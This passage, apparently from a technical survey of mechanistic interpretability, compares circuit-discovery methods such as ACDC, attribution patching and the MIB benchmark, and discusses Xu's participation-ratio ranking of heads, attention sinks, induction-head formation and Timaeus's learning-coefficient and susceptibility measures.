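Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had found by hand. Besides the name task and the Python documentation task, they used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the method perfectly separates the edges found by hand from the rest and about 0.5 if it ranks edges at random.

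| Task | KL divergence, counterfactual values | Task metric, counterfactual values | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Later year | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

With the settings in the first column, ACDC beat two older methods on all three tasks. In one run on the later-year task, it kept 68 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit. But on the first two tasks, changing the metric or the replacement value brought its performance close to random guessing. ACDC also tended to miss heads that work against the right answer. On the name task, it recovered them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that are not in the hand-found circuit.

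To test ACDC on induction, the researchers used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and 305 edges. They prompted it with web texts containing the pattern A B … A B and compared predictions only at the second B. ACDC recovered both known induction heads and the previous-token head, whether it replaced activations with counterfactual values or with zeros. The researchers had no hand-made list of edges to compare with, so they judged circuits by their size and their KL divergence from the full model. ACDC did slightly better than the older methods for circuits with more than 20 edges, though good results depended on the order in which it visited the heads.

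Edge attribution patching did better than ACDC on two of the three hand-found circuits, even though its estimates were inaccurate. Syed and colleagues got even better results on the Python task by first discarding most edges with edge attribution patching, then running ACDC on the rest. They did not test induction.

Hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard because the people who found them may have missed some edges and included others that do nothing. A circuit can also match a hand-found one closely and still not work. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90 percent of the components in the hand-found name circuit. That circuit recovered none of the model's performance.

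### Faithfulness and the current benchmark

Later work therefore relies more on faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces when everything outside it is ablated. With $m$ as the metric, $C$ as the circuit, $N$ as the full model and $\varnothing$ as the model with everything ablated, Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

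If the metric is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that hurt performance. To avoid judging a method by a single circuit size, the MIB benchmark measures the distance $|1 - f|$ for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges and averages it over that range. Zero is the best score. These are the results for the name task:

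| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

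Integrated gradients between the two inputs did best on average over all tasks. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, possibly because it takes so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer prompts. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing.

The benchmark also shows roughly how much the counterfactual prompts contribute. When edge attribution patching used average activations instead of counterfactual ones, its score on GPT-2 small worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark itself, which also uses counterfactual activations to test the circuits.

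High scores on MIB don't guarantee a working circuit on other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared integrated gradients with ACDC, which MIB did not include, on a copying task in Pythia, a family of public models. In the four models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from integrated gradients gave the right token in 2 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 88 to 96 percent for ACDC circuits of the same size. Ranking edges one by one can select edges that don't connect to each other, whereas ACDC tests each removal on the circuit that remains. Finding the full set of ACDC circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

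### The same task with rarer words

The researchers built that set to find out how much a circuit depends on the chosen prompts. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model then had to predict the target. For the counterfactual, they replaced the second copy of the five words with other random words.

The task stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common in Pythia's training text, or from a mixture. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each of these five sources in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges they shared divided by the number of edges in at least one of them.

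| Model | Overlap, same source | Overlap, different sources | Accuracy gain on own source | Accuracy gain on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 points | 10 points |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30 points | 28 points |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45 points | 43 points |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51 points | 49 points |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 76 points | 73 points |

The models seem to use partly different circuits for rare and common words, judging by overlap alone. The difference between the two overlap columns is small but statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges.

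The last two columns show a test of whether the edges that differ between sources have different functions. The researchers started with the edges common to all five sources, added edges specific to one source and measured accuracy on every source. The added edges raised accuracy almost as much on other words as on the words they came from. These gains are as large as the whole gap between the common edges and the complete circuits, so the added edges seem to include all of a circuit's edges outside the common set, not just those unique to one source.

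Two further results suggest a single mechanism. In the four larger models, edges that appeared for at least three of the five sources closed at least 99 percent of the gap. The researchers also inserted the residual stream from the last position of one prompt into a prompt with words from another band. The model then predicted the first prompt's target in at least 94 percent of cases, about as often as when both prompts used the same band.

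Circuits still performed slightly better on their own words, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros, but the three largest models could then barely do the task, which left little performance to compare. Some weak specialisation is therefore possible. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that circuits with different edges worked almost equally well across word bands, although this time rarer words did not produce larger circuits.

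The tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers in which an opening token indicated whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. The overlap between ACDC circuits was 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

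### What low overlap can mean

Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that they work differently. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two ACDC runs on the same kind of prompt shared only 39 percent of their edges, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other's prompts. When several paths through the model can do the same job, small differences between prompts can determine which one remains after pruning. Comparing circuits therefore requires knowing how much they vary between repeated searches of a single model.

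Overlap also depends on whether one counts edges or heads. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads with the canonical induction attention pattern were in the core shared by every source, although most edges varied. But counting only components hides how incomplete a list of edges is. Accuracy rose by 85 points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in that model's core, instead of only the selected edges.

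The choice of counterfactual limits what even the agreement between these circuits can show. The counterfactual changed only the second copy of the five words, and earlier positions in a transformer cannot depend on later ones. The previous-token head therefore wrote the same information at the target word in both prompts, and ACDC never removed that information when it swapped in counterfactual values to find these circuits. As a result, the circuits cannot show whether that step, the K-composition at the centre of the induction circuit, uses the same edges for rare and common words.

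Comparing separately trained models is harder still, because a researcher cannot run one model's circuit inside the other to see whether it does the same job. If their circuits share few edges, the models may use different mechanisms, or the search may have found different paths through the same mechanism.

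## Ranking heads by how varied their outputs are

ACDC and attribution patching start from a behaviour and require someone to write prompts that elicit it. Xu instead starts by ranking heads by how varied their outputs are. A head that looks something up should produce a different output each time, while a head that does nothing in particular should produce much the same output whatever the text. Xu then uses two further steps to find out which heads carry out a given task.

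### The participation ratio

For each head, Xu records the output at one chosen position in each of 2,000 sequences. The result is a matrix with a row for each sequence and a column for each dimension of the output. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is the exponential of the entropy of their squared shares:

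$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If the output is spread equally over four directions, the ratio is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 1.18, because almost all of the output lies along one direction. A head that always writes the same vector scores 1. Other fields often define the participation ratio as $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which gives 1.06 in the second example. Values computed in the two ways are therefore not comparable.

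The ratio doesn't depend on the size of a head's outputs. Dividing them all by ten leaves the shares unchanged, so a head with very small outputs can score as high as one with large outputs. The formula also includes the constant part of the output, so a head that adds a large fixed vector scores low even if the rest of its output varies.

To rank heads, Xu adds up the ratio over training, where $t$ runs over saved snapshots of the model:

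$$I = \sum_t \max(\text{PR}_t - 1,\, 0)\; \Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

The logarithm gives every tenfold increase in training text the same weight. A head that stays at 21 from 1 to 10 billion tokens gains $20 \times \ln 10 \approx 46$. A head that is at 41 only from 10 to 20 billion tokens gains $40 \times \ln 2 \approx 28$. The integral therefore favours heads whose outputs stay varied for a long time.

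A simpler measure is the spread, which is a head's highest ratio during training minus its lowest. It fails on the Pythia models because it ranks first-layer heads near the top for losing variety. Their ratios start at about 60, because untrained attention mixes many random tokens, and later fall to between 2 and 30.

### From a ranking to a circuit

The second step is a screen for attention patterns. Xu measures how much each head attends to six kinds of position: the token after an earlier copy of the current one (induction), the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token itself, and a few recent tokens. The score, called selectivity, compares this attention with an even spread over the other positions. With $T$ tokens in the context and $k$ target positions, Xu defines it as

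$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

A head belongs to the induction circuit if its induction selectivity is at least 50. Xu's sequences have 256 tokens and one target, so a head at this threshold puts about 20 percent of its attention on the target.

In the third step, Xu removes all the selected heads together and measures how often the model still predicts the right token. Xu compares the result with a matched-random control and with removing every head in the same layers. Xu sets each head's output to zero before $W_O$ mixes the heads, which avoids the bug Huang found.

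| Step | What it measures | Supervision it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | Variety of outputs at the final A of A B … A | A data set and a position chosen for one behaviour |
| Attention screen | Attention to particular positions | A named attention pattern |
| Group ablation | Accuracy at predicting B | Correct answers |

Xu describes the first step as needing no labels, but the data set and position are already specific to induction. The same formula could give a different ranking on ordinary text or at another position.

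Xu cannot have used the printed definition of selectivity. Attention to a target is at most 1, so under that definition the highest possible selectivity with 256 tokens and one target is 255. But Xu reports 681 for an induction head, 27,776 for a previous-token head, and about 98 million for another.

Dividing by the attention that the other positions actually receive would explain such numbers. If the target receives a share $a$, the selectivity is then $255a/(1-a)$, which has no upper limit and is about 25,000 at $a = 0.99$. Xu's results for one small model use a measured baseline of this kind. With this baseline, the threshold of 50 would correspond to 16 percent of a head's attention instead of 20, so the choice of heads would change little. But the very large values mainly reflect how little attention is left over, so averages that include them are not very informative.

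A control based on a single random draw of heads can also be misleading. When Xu removed one such draw from Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from 4 to 36 percent. Across eight more draws, accuracy averaged 8 percent and ranged from under 1 to 28 percent. Xu could not find the cause and recommends at least five draws whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

### Six small models with a secret code

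Xu's most detailed test used six models, trained from different seeds on simple children's stories. Each had 51 million parameters and 128 heads across eight layers. Some of the texts contained the phrase "the secret code is" followed by one of 512 codewords, and later asked for the code. All six models learned to answer.

Here Xu selected heads by the spread of their ratio, not the integral. For seed 42, Xu measured the spread between training steps 200 and 1,000, when the model learns to answer. Choosing that period uses information about the task. In four first-layer heads, the ratio rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25, out of a possible 32. No other head had a spread above 12.

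| Heads removed from seed 42 at step 4,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The four selected heads | 0.15 |
| Four other first-layer heads | 0.85 |
| All 16 first-layer heads | 0.13 |

The task is spread across the four heads, since removing any one of them left accuracy at 0.60 or above. When the model answers, each head places 14 to 27 percent of its attention on the codeword.

Xu compares these heads to induction heads, but a first-layer head cannot carry out the two-step lookup. With only 512 codewords, the heads could learn to attend to any codeword and copy it. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking can find heads that retrieve information, but the heads it found in this seed are probably not induction heads.

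In the other five seeds, Xu selected four to six heads from the last three layers, but the choice was less clear. In seeds 271 and 149, the selected heads had spreads of only 9 to 11, so the cutoff of 19 that isolates the four heads in seed 42 would have selected none of them.

The ablation results contradict a figure caption in the paper, which states that removing one seed's heads has no effect on another seed's model. In seed 271, accuracy was 0.53 with all heads. Removing the model's own selected heads lowered it to 0.27, and removing the four heads with the same numbers as seed 42's selected heads lowered it to 0.25. Removing random heads from the late layers left it at 0.52.

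Xu acknowledges the damage and concludes that both seeds use these four first-layer heads. If so, the ranking missed heads in seed 271 that matter as much as the ones it selected. But the control for seed 271 covers only the late layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done the same damage. This is a serious possibility because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no obvious reason for the same four numbers to matter in a separately trained model.

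### Success at 124 million parameters, failure at 410 million

Xu next applied the method to models trained on ordinary text. The first was a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Of the 30 heads with the highest integrals, 28 matched one of the six attention patterns. Fourteen attended mainly to the current token and nine to the previous token. The other five were induction heads.

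So the heads ranked highest tend to have a recognisable pattern, but most of them do not perform induction, even though Xu measured them on induction sequences. This is probably because A is a different random token in each sequence, so any head that copies information about the current token produces varied outputs, whether or not it looks anything up.

Removing six top-ranked heads cut accuracy on the induction sequences from 16.1 to 0.85 percent, while the matched-random control cut it to 10.6 percent. Three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with at most one point for each of the other three. The six apparently come from the ranking by spread, because the head ranked fifth by integral is not among them.

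Xu prefers the integral partly because the five heads it ranks highest have an average selectivity of 5,791, compared with 155 for the five ranked highest by the spread. Nearly all of the 5,791 average comes from one previous-token head with a selectivity of 27,776, so the comparison is weak evidence that the integral is better in general.

In Pythia 410M, which has 384 heads, the ranking no longer found the induction circuit:

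| Heads removed | Accuracy on induction sequences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | |
| Six top-ranked heads | 2.1% | 43% |
| Eight heads with induction selectivity of at least 100 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Eleven heads with induction selectivity of at least 50 | 0.0% | 100% |

Xu found the eleven heads by screening every head for the induction pattern, ignoring the ranking. Only three were among the top 30 by integral. The percentages look more dramatic than the counts, since 3.7 percent of 2,000 sequences is 74 correct answers. Xu also reports no matched-random control for this model. Still, the two sets clearly differ. Induction in the larger model depends on more heads, each with a weaker pattern than the best heads of the 124-million-parameter model. Most of these heads rank too low for the first step to find.

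Xu also reports that 17 to 19 percent of heads do identifiable specialised work in models from 124 to 410 million parameters. That figure mostly reflects how many heads Xu classified. In each model, Xu classified only the top 21 percent of heads (30 of 144 or 80 of 384), so the result could not be higher than 21 percent. By Xu's count, most heads in Pythia 410M attend selectively to the first token, which is one of the patterns that qualify as specialised work.

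### Why attention sinks defeat the ranking

A head that places most of its attention on the first token, whatever the text, is an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) attributes this pattern to the softmax, which forces attention weights to sum to one even when no token is relevant to the head. The excess attention goes to the first token, whose small value vector keeps the head's output small.

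*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduced this in a single head trained to output nothing for some tokens and to copy the others. The head learned to give one token a value vector near zero and to attend to that token whenever it had to output nothing.

Sinks are very common in larger models. In the three models of about one billion active parameters that Xu studied, attention to the first token is the strongest pattern in 54 to 78 percent of heads. The threshold for this label is a selectivity of 30, or roughly a tenth of the head's attention, so not all of these heads are idle.

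Many sinks score higher than induction heads throughout training, although by Xu's reasoning a sink should score close to 1 because it attends to the same place every time. Xu does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that the participation ratio does not depend on the size of a head's outputs. Suppose a head gives 90 percent of its attention to a first token with a value of zero and divides the remaining 10 percent among other tokens. Its output is a tenth as large as it would be without the sink, but it varies along the same directions in the same proportions, so the participation ratio is the same.

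Many heads from the first two layers also rank near the top. These layers contain no sinks in any of Xu's models, but their heads' outputs vary with almost any change in the tokens. Together, the two groups push the induction heads down the list.

Discarding every sink would not solve the problem, because one head can have two functions. In Pythia 410M, a head whose strongest pattern is attention to the first token also has an induction selectivity of 124. Removing that head alone halved the model's accuracy on induction.

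Other ablations have had mixed results on how much sinks matter. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing single heads with the strongest sinks from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B had little effect on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that handle several kinds of input and found that removing some heads improved performance, while removing others with similar sink scores reduced it.

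Xu's remedy is to screen all heads for the pattern of interest, even when another pattern is stronger. This works in the larger models, but it no longer uses the participation ratio to choose heads. Instead, it searches for a named attention pattern, much like the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues.

Such a search needs the ablation step, because a head can have the expected pattern without contributing to the task. In Pythia 1B, for example, removing the five heads that attend most selectively to the correct name raised accuracy on the Mary-and-John name task by 7 percentage points (Xu, 2026, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*).

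*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) ranks heads without task-specific data. The method averages a head's attention from each vocabulary token to each other one over a large body of text, uses these averages to predict the head's output, and ranks heads by how far the actual output departs from the prediction. A head that always attends to the first token is predictable in this sense, but an induction head is not, because where it attends depends on what came earlier in the text.

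On ordinary text, this ranking puts known in-context heads near the top, along with heads that track position or content. Finding out what each head does therefore takes further work, but the ranking doesn't require building sequences with a repeated pair or choosing the position at which to read the head.

### Heads that leave the circuit during training

Computing the integral requires snapshots from throughout training, which raises the question of how early the method could find a circuit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) applied the screen to snapshots of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token.

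| Model | Training tokens when the screen finds about two-thirds of the final heads | Share of all training | Overlap of first and final circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 41 billion | 0.8% | 0.29 |

The final circuits have only three or four heads, so "two-thirds" refers to two heads in each model, though in OLMoE two heads is half. The overlap is the number of heads the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

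The two results are consistent because the early screen also finds heads that later drop out. In Pythia 1B, five heads pass the screen at 6 billion tokens. These include two of the three heads in the final circuit, so the early screen finds two-thirds of it. The other three later drop out. The early and final circuits share two heads out of six in total, so their overlap is only a third.

Some of the heads that dropped out were among the strongest at first. The selectivity of OLMoE's top two early heads fell from above 150 to 3 or less. In OLMo, no head dropped out, so the low overlap comes entirely from heads that joined later. Each model was trained only once, and the heads that leave or join would probably differ in another run.

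A head that loses the induction pattern may still matter for induction. Xu tested this by removing such heads at the end of training:

| Heads removed at the end of training | What they had become | Change in induction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three former induction heads in Pythia 1B | Attention sinks | +0.3 points |
| One former induction head in OLMoE | Attention sink | −0.3 points |
| Another former induction head in OLMoE | Attends to earlier copies of the current token | −3.1 points |
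| An OLMoE head that never had the induction pattern | Attends to earlier copies of the current token | −3.2 points |

OLMoE's accuracy with all heads in place was only 4.8 percent, so a loss of 3 points is large. Removing random heads from the same layer as the last head in the table lowered accuracy by about half a point. The former induction heads that became sinks therefore no longer contribute to the circuit, while heads that attend to earlier copies still do. The induction screen cannot find the heads that attend to earlier copies, because it measures only attention to the token after the copy.

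Xu regards finding the earlier copy as a normal step of induction. This is true of induction by Q-composition, which Olsson and colleagues found evidence of in GPT-2, but not of induction by K-composition. Xu did not test which of the two OLMoE uses. Heads that find the earlier copy matter only in OLMoE, so they may be peculiar to that model.

Induction heads can keep their function as training continues. When a developer trained the 124-million-parameter model further on a second collection of web text, the same five heads passed the induction screen before and after, although this extra training was short. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve strongest induction heads in each of their three-billion-parameter models back through training. In a model that grew by duplicating layers, most of the twelve were copies of early induction heads that had kept their function.

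In all three of Xu's models, heads that became sinks stayed sinks, and most sinks formed long after the induction heads. OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens but no sinks until after 52 billion. Between 117 and 264 billion tokens, the share of heads that are sinks jumped from 7 to 70 percent. Ranking OLMo's heads by participation ratio before that jump would avoid the sinks but not the varied heads in the first two layers. Xu does not report such a ranking.

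### Can a head be identified before it forms?

Finding two of the final heads after 1 percent of training is not a prediction, because those heads already have the induction pattern by then. Xu makes a separate claim about the period before. In all ten of the final induction heads in the three models, the participation ratio was high at or before the first snapshot at which induction selectivity passed 50. The main example is the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B:

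| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The ratio rises tenfold while the head still has no induction pattern. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead, from 0.54 to 6.3 billion tokens. But there is no snapshot between 1.07 and 6.3 billion, so selectivity could have passed 50 soon after 1.07 billion, and the lead could be only about twofold. In OLMoE, some final heads already pass the screen in the first public snapshot, at 20 billion tokens, so nobody can tell which came first.

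A larger problem is that Xu chose these ten heads because they ended up as induction heads. The ratio is only predictive if it rises less often in the other heads. One could test this by ranking all 128 heads in Pythia 1B by their ratio at 0.54 billion tokens and counting how many of the top ones later joined the induction circuit, but Xu does not report this count. The ratio also rises in heads that become sinks, two to four snapshots before they reach the threshold, so a high value early in training does not distinguish a future induction head from a future sink.

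*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) tested a similar question using model weights and got a negative result. The paper studied rotary position encoding, which most current language models use. This encoding rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by angles that grow with position, which lets attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. Part of a head's QK circuit then responds to direction, treating the token before differently from the token after. In fully trained models with this encoding, the strongest previous-token heads stand out on measures of this rotational structure.

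Li examined 22 snapshots each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M to find out whether this structure comes first. Before downloading any of them, Li asked in writing whether one could tell in advance which head would become the previous-token head.

The directional share of the QK circuit could not identify the previous-token head before its behaviour appeared. At step 512, the head already gave 37 percent of its attention to the previous token, but its directional share ranked in the bottom 4 percent of heads in both models. By step 1,000, its attention to the previous token had reached 95 percent, and its rank was in the top 10 percent. The structure appeared together with the behaviour and continued to strengthen afterwards.

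The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Xu measured outputs on induction sequences and claimed an early signal for induction heads, whereas Li measured weights to look for a previous-token head. Xu also found no early signal for previous-token heads, since the ratio and the attention pattern rose at the same snapshot. Li tested one family of models and a few spectral measures, so another property of the weights might still work. But Li tested whether the right head could be singled out from all the others, which Xu's early signal does not show.

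Starting weights are a poor guide too, as Musat and colleagues found in their three-layer model. Weights are more informative once training is over. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much rotary encoding changes a head's QK matrix $W_{QK}$ as the distance between tokens grows. If $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ is the matrix at distance $\Delta$, the score is the average over a range of distances of

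$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}(\Delta) - W_{QK}(0) \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}(0) \rVert_F^2}$$

An induction head matches tokens by content, regardless of their position, so it should score low. In four fully trained models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this score and a behavioural induction score ranged from −0.74 to −0.55.

The calculation needs no text, answers or chosen position, so it is closer to label-free than the participation ratio. It is still a coarse way to search, because finding the ten strongest induction heads in the seven-billion-parameter model requires checking the lowest-scoring 30 percent of heads, and a low score does not mean that a head performs induction. Bento did not examine training snapshots, so it is unknown whether future induction heads have low scores before they start to match tokens.

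## Measuring how heads respond to changes in the data

Bento scores heads from their trained weights alone. Another method is to change a head's weights slightly, many times, and record which predictions get worse. If the changes that do the most general damage also raise the loss on repeated text the most, the head probably helps to predict repeated text.

Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, have developed two measures of this kind. The refined local learning coefficient gives one number for each head, and the susceptibility gives one for each head-token pair. Both use next-token loss on ordinary text, so nobody has to write prompts, mark correct answers or describe an attention pattern beforehand.

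### How freely a head's weights can move

A trained network usually has many neighbouring weight settings that work equally well. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how tightly the data constrain the weights. Let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the trained model's. The coefficient depends on how much this volume shrinks when $t$ halves:

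$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

Suppose that only one weight $w$ matters and that the loss rises as $w^2$. The allowed range runs from $-\sqrt{t}$ to $\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides the range's length by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss rises as $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. If the loss depends on two weights as $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the pair has $\lambda = 1/2$ instead of 1.

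*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* refined this measure so that it varies the weights of only one component and can use the loss on one type of text, such as computer code.

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a transformer, so the researchers estimate the coefficient from samples. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeatedly moves the weights a little way down the loss, adds random noise and pulls them back towards their trained values $w^*$. The samples roughly follow the distribution

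$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta\, L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2\Big)$$

where $L(w)$ is the average loss, $n\beta$ sets how strongly the samples favour a low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they stay near $w^*$. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss over the samples. With $n\beta = 30$, the value used for the small model described next, an average rise of 0.1 nats gives an estimate of 3.

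That model has 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. Its induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7, both in the second layer (the researchers number layers and heads from zero). The researchers tracked each head's coefficient through training and grouped the curves automatically. The groups matched the types of head they had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads with a simple function such as induction ended up with low coefficients. Heads with higher coefficients had memorised more combinations of tokens that often occur together.

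At the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 had almost the same coefficient on the general mix of text. On code, the coefficient for 1:6 was clearly higher, which suggested that it was more specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this. The repeated patterns whose prediction worsened most when 1:6 was removed contained more punctuation and special characters than those most affected by removing 1:7.

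The theory behind these estimates assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which nobody can confirm and which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true coefficients of a transformer are also unknown, so the researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values. Because the measure averages over a whole body of text, it cannot show which individual predictions a head affects.

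### From a head to a single token

In *Structural Inference*, Garrett Baker and colleagues at Timaeus used the same kind of sampling to measure the effect on individual predictions. For one head and one token $y$ after a context $x$, the method has four steps:

1. Draw about 100 settings of the head's weights near their trained values, with all other weights fixed.
2. For each draw, record how much the average loss on ordinary text rises.
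3. For the same draw, record the loss on $y$ after $x$, and subtract the average loss.
4. Calculate the covariance of these two quantities over the draws, and reverse its sign.

With $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w)$ as the loss on that token, the susceptibility of component $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big(L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big)$$

Here is a made-up example with three draws and three tokens. The last three columns give each token's loss minus the average loss.

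| Draw | Rise in average loss | Token the head promotes | Token the head suppresses | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.027 | +0.027 | 0 |

For the promoted token, changes that do more general damage also make the token harder to predict, so the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues say the head "expresses" this continuation. For the suppressed token, the same changes make it easier to predict, so the susceptibility is positive. In practice, the researchers first subtract each head's average over all tokens. A negative value then means the head supports this continuation more than it supports a typical one.

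The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material responds to a magnetic field. Here, a small change in the data takes the place of the field. Suppose that a share $h$ of the data now consists of $y$ after $x$. Weight settings that predict $y$ badly become less probable, by a factor of roughly $\exp(-n\beta h(\ell_{xy} - L))$. If those settings also tend to have a high average loss, the expected rise in average loss goes down. The susceptibility is the rate of this change:

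$$\chi^C_{xy} = \frac{1}{n\beta}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h} \big\langle L(w) - L(w^*) \big\rangle_h \,\Big|_{h=0}$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the head's possible weight settings. The covariance gives this derivative without retraining, but the derivative describes how a theoretical distribution of weights would shift. Weights learned by ordinary training may not shift in the same way.

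The same head can promote a token in some contexts and suppress it in others. For head 1:7, the slash has a positive susceptibility in web addresses and a negative one in phrases that offer alternatives, such as "saving/committing". For head 0:0, "to" has a positive susceptibility in ordinary English sentences and a negative one in LaTeX formulas, where it is part of the command for an arrow.

Susceptibilities also differ from ablation results. Baker and colleagues compared the two token by token for two heads on two data sets and found almost no correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information. But ablation therefore does not confirm the individual values, so the evidence for the method has to come from patterns across many tokens and heads.

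### The induction circuit in four small models

To look for such patterns, the researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen sources, including patents, emails, court opinions and code. They made a table for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the columns vary together. These were the first three components in the model with induction heads 1:6 and 1:7:

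| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Heads | Main contrast among tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads alike | Word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns against word beginnings and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit against the other heads | Word endings against induction patterns |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket-matching heads and a few others | Closing brackets against other tokens |

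The second component separates heads 1:6 and 1:7 from the other six heads in their layer. In the first layer, it separates two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, and one head that attends to the current token, 0:5, from the rest. These five heads tend to promote the second half of a repeated pair and suppress word endings, while the remaining heads tend to do the opposite.

The simplest account of induction does not include the current-token head. But the causal scrubbing experiments on a similar two-layer model showed that induction heads adapt to how first-layer heads change the current token's vector. Head 0:5 may therefore help form the query.

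Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models, trained from different seeds. In all four, the second component separated the heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

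The method therefore finds the same kind of circuit in each model, although the head indices differ. Matching particular heads across many seeds is a separate problem.

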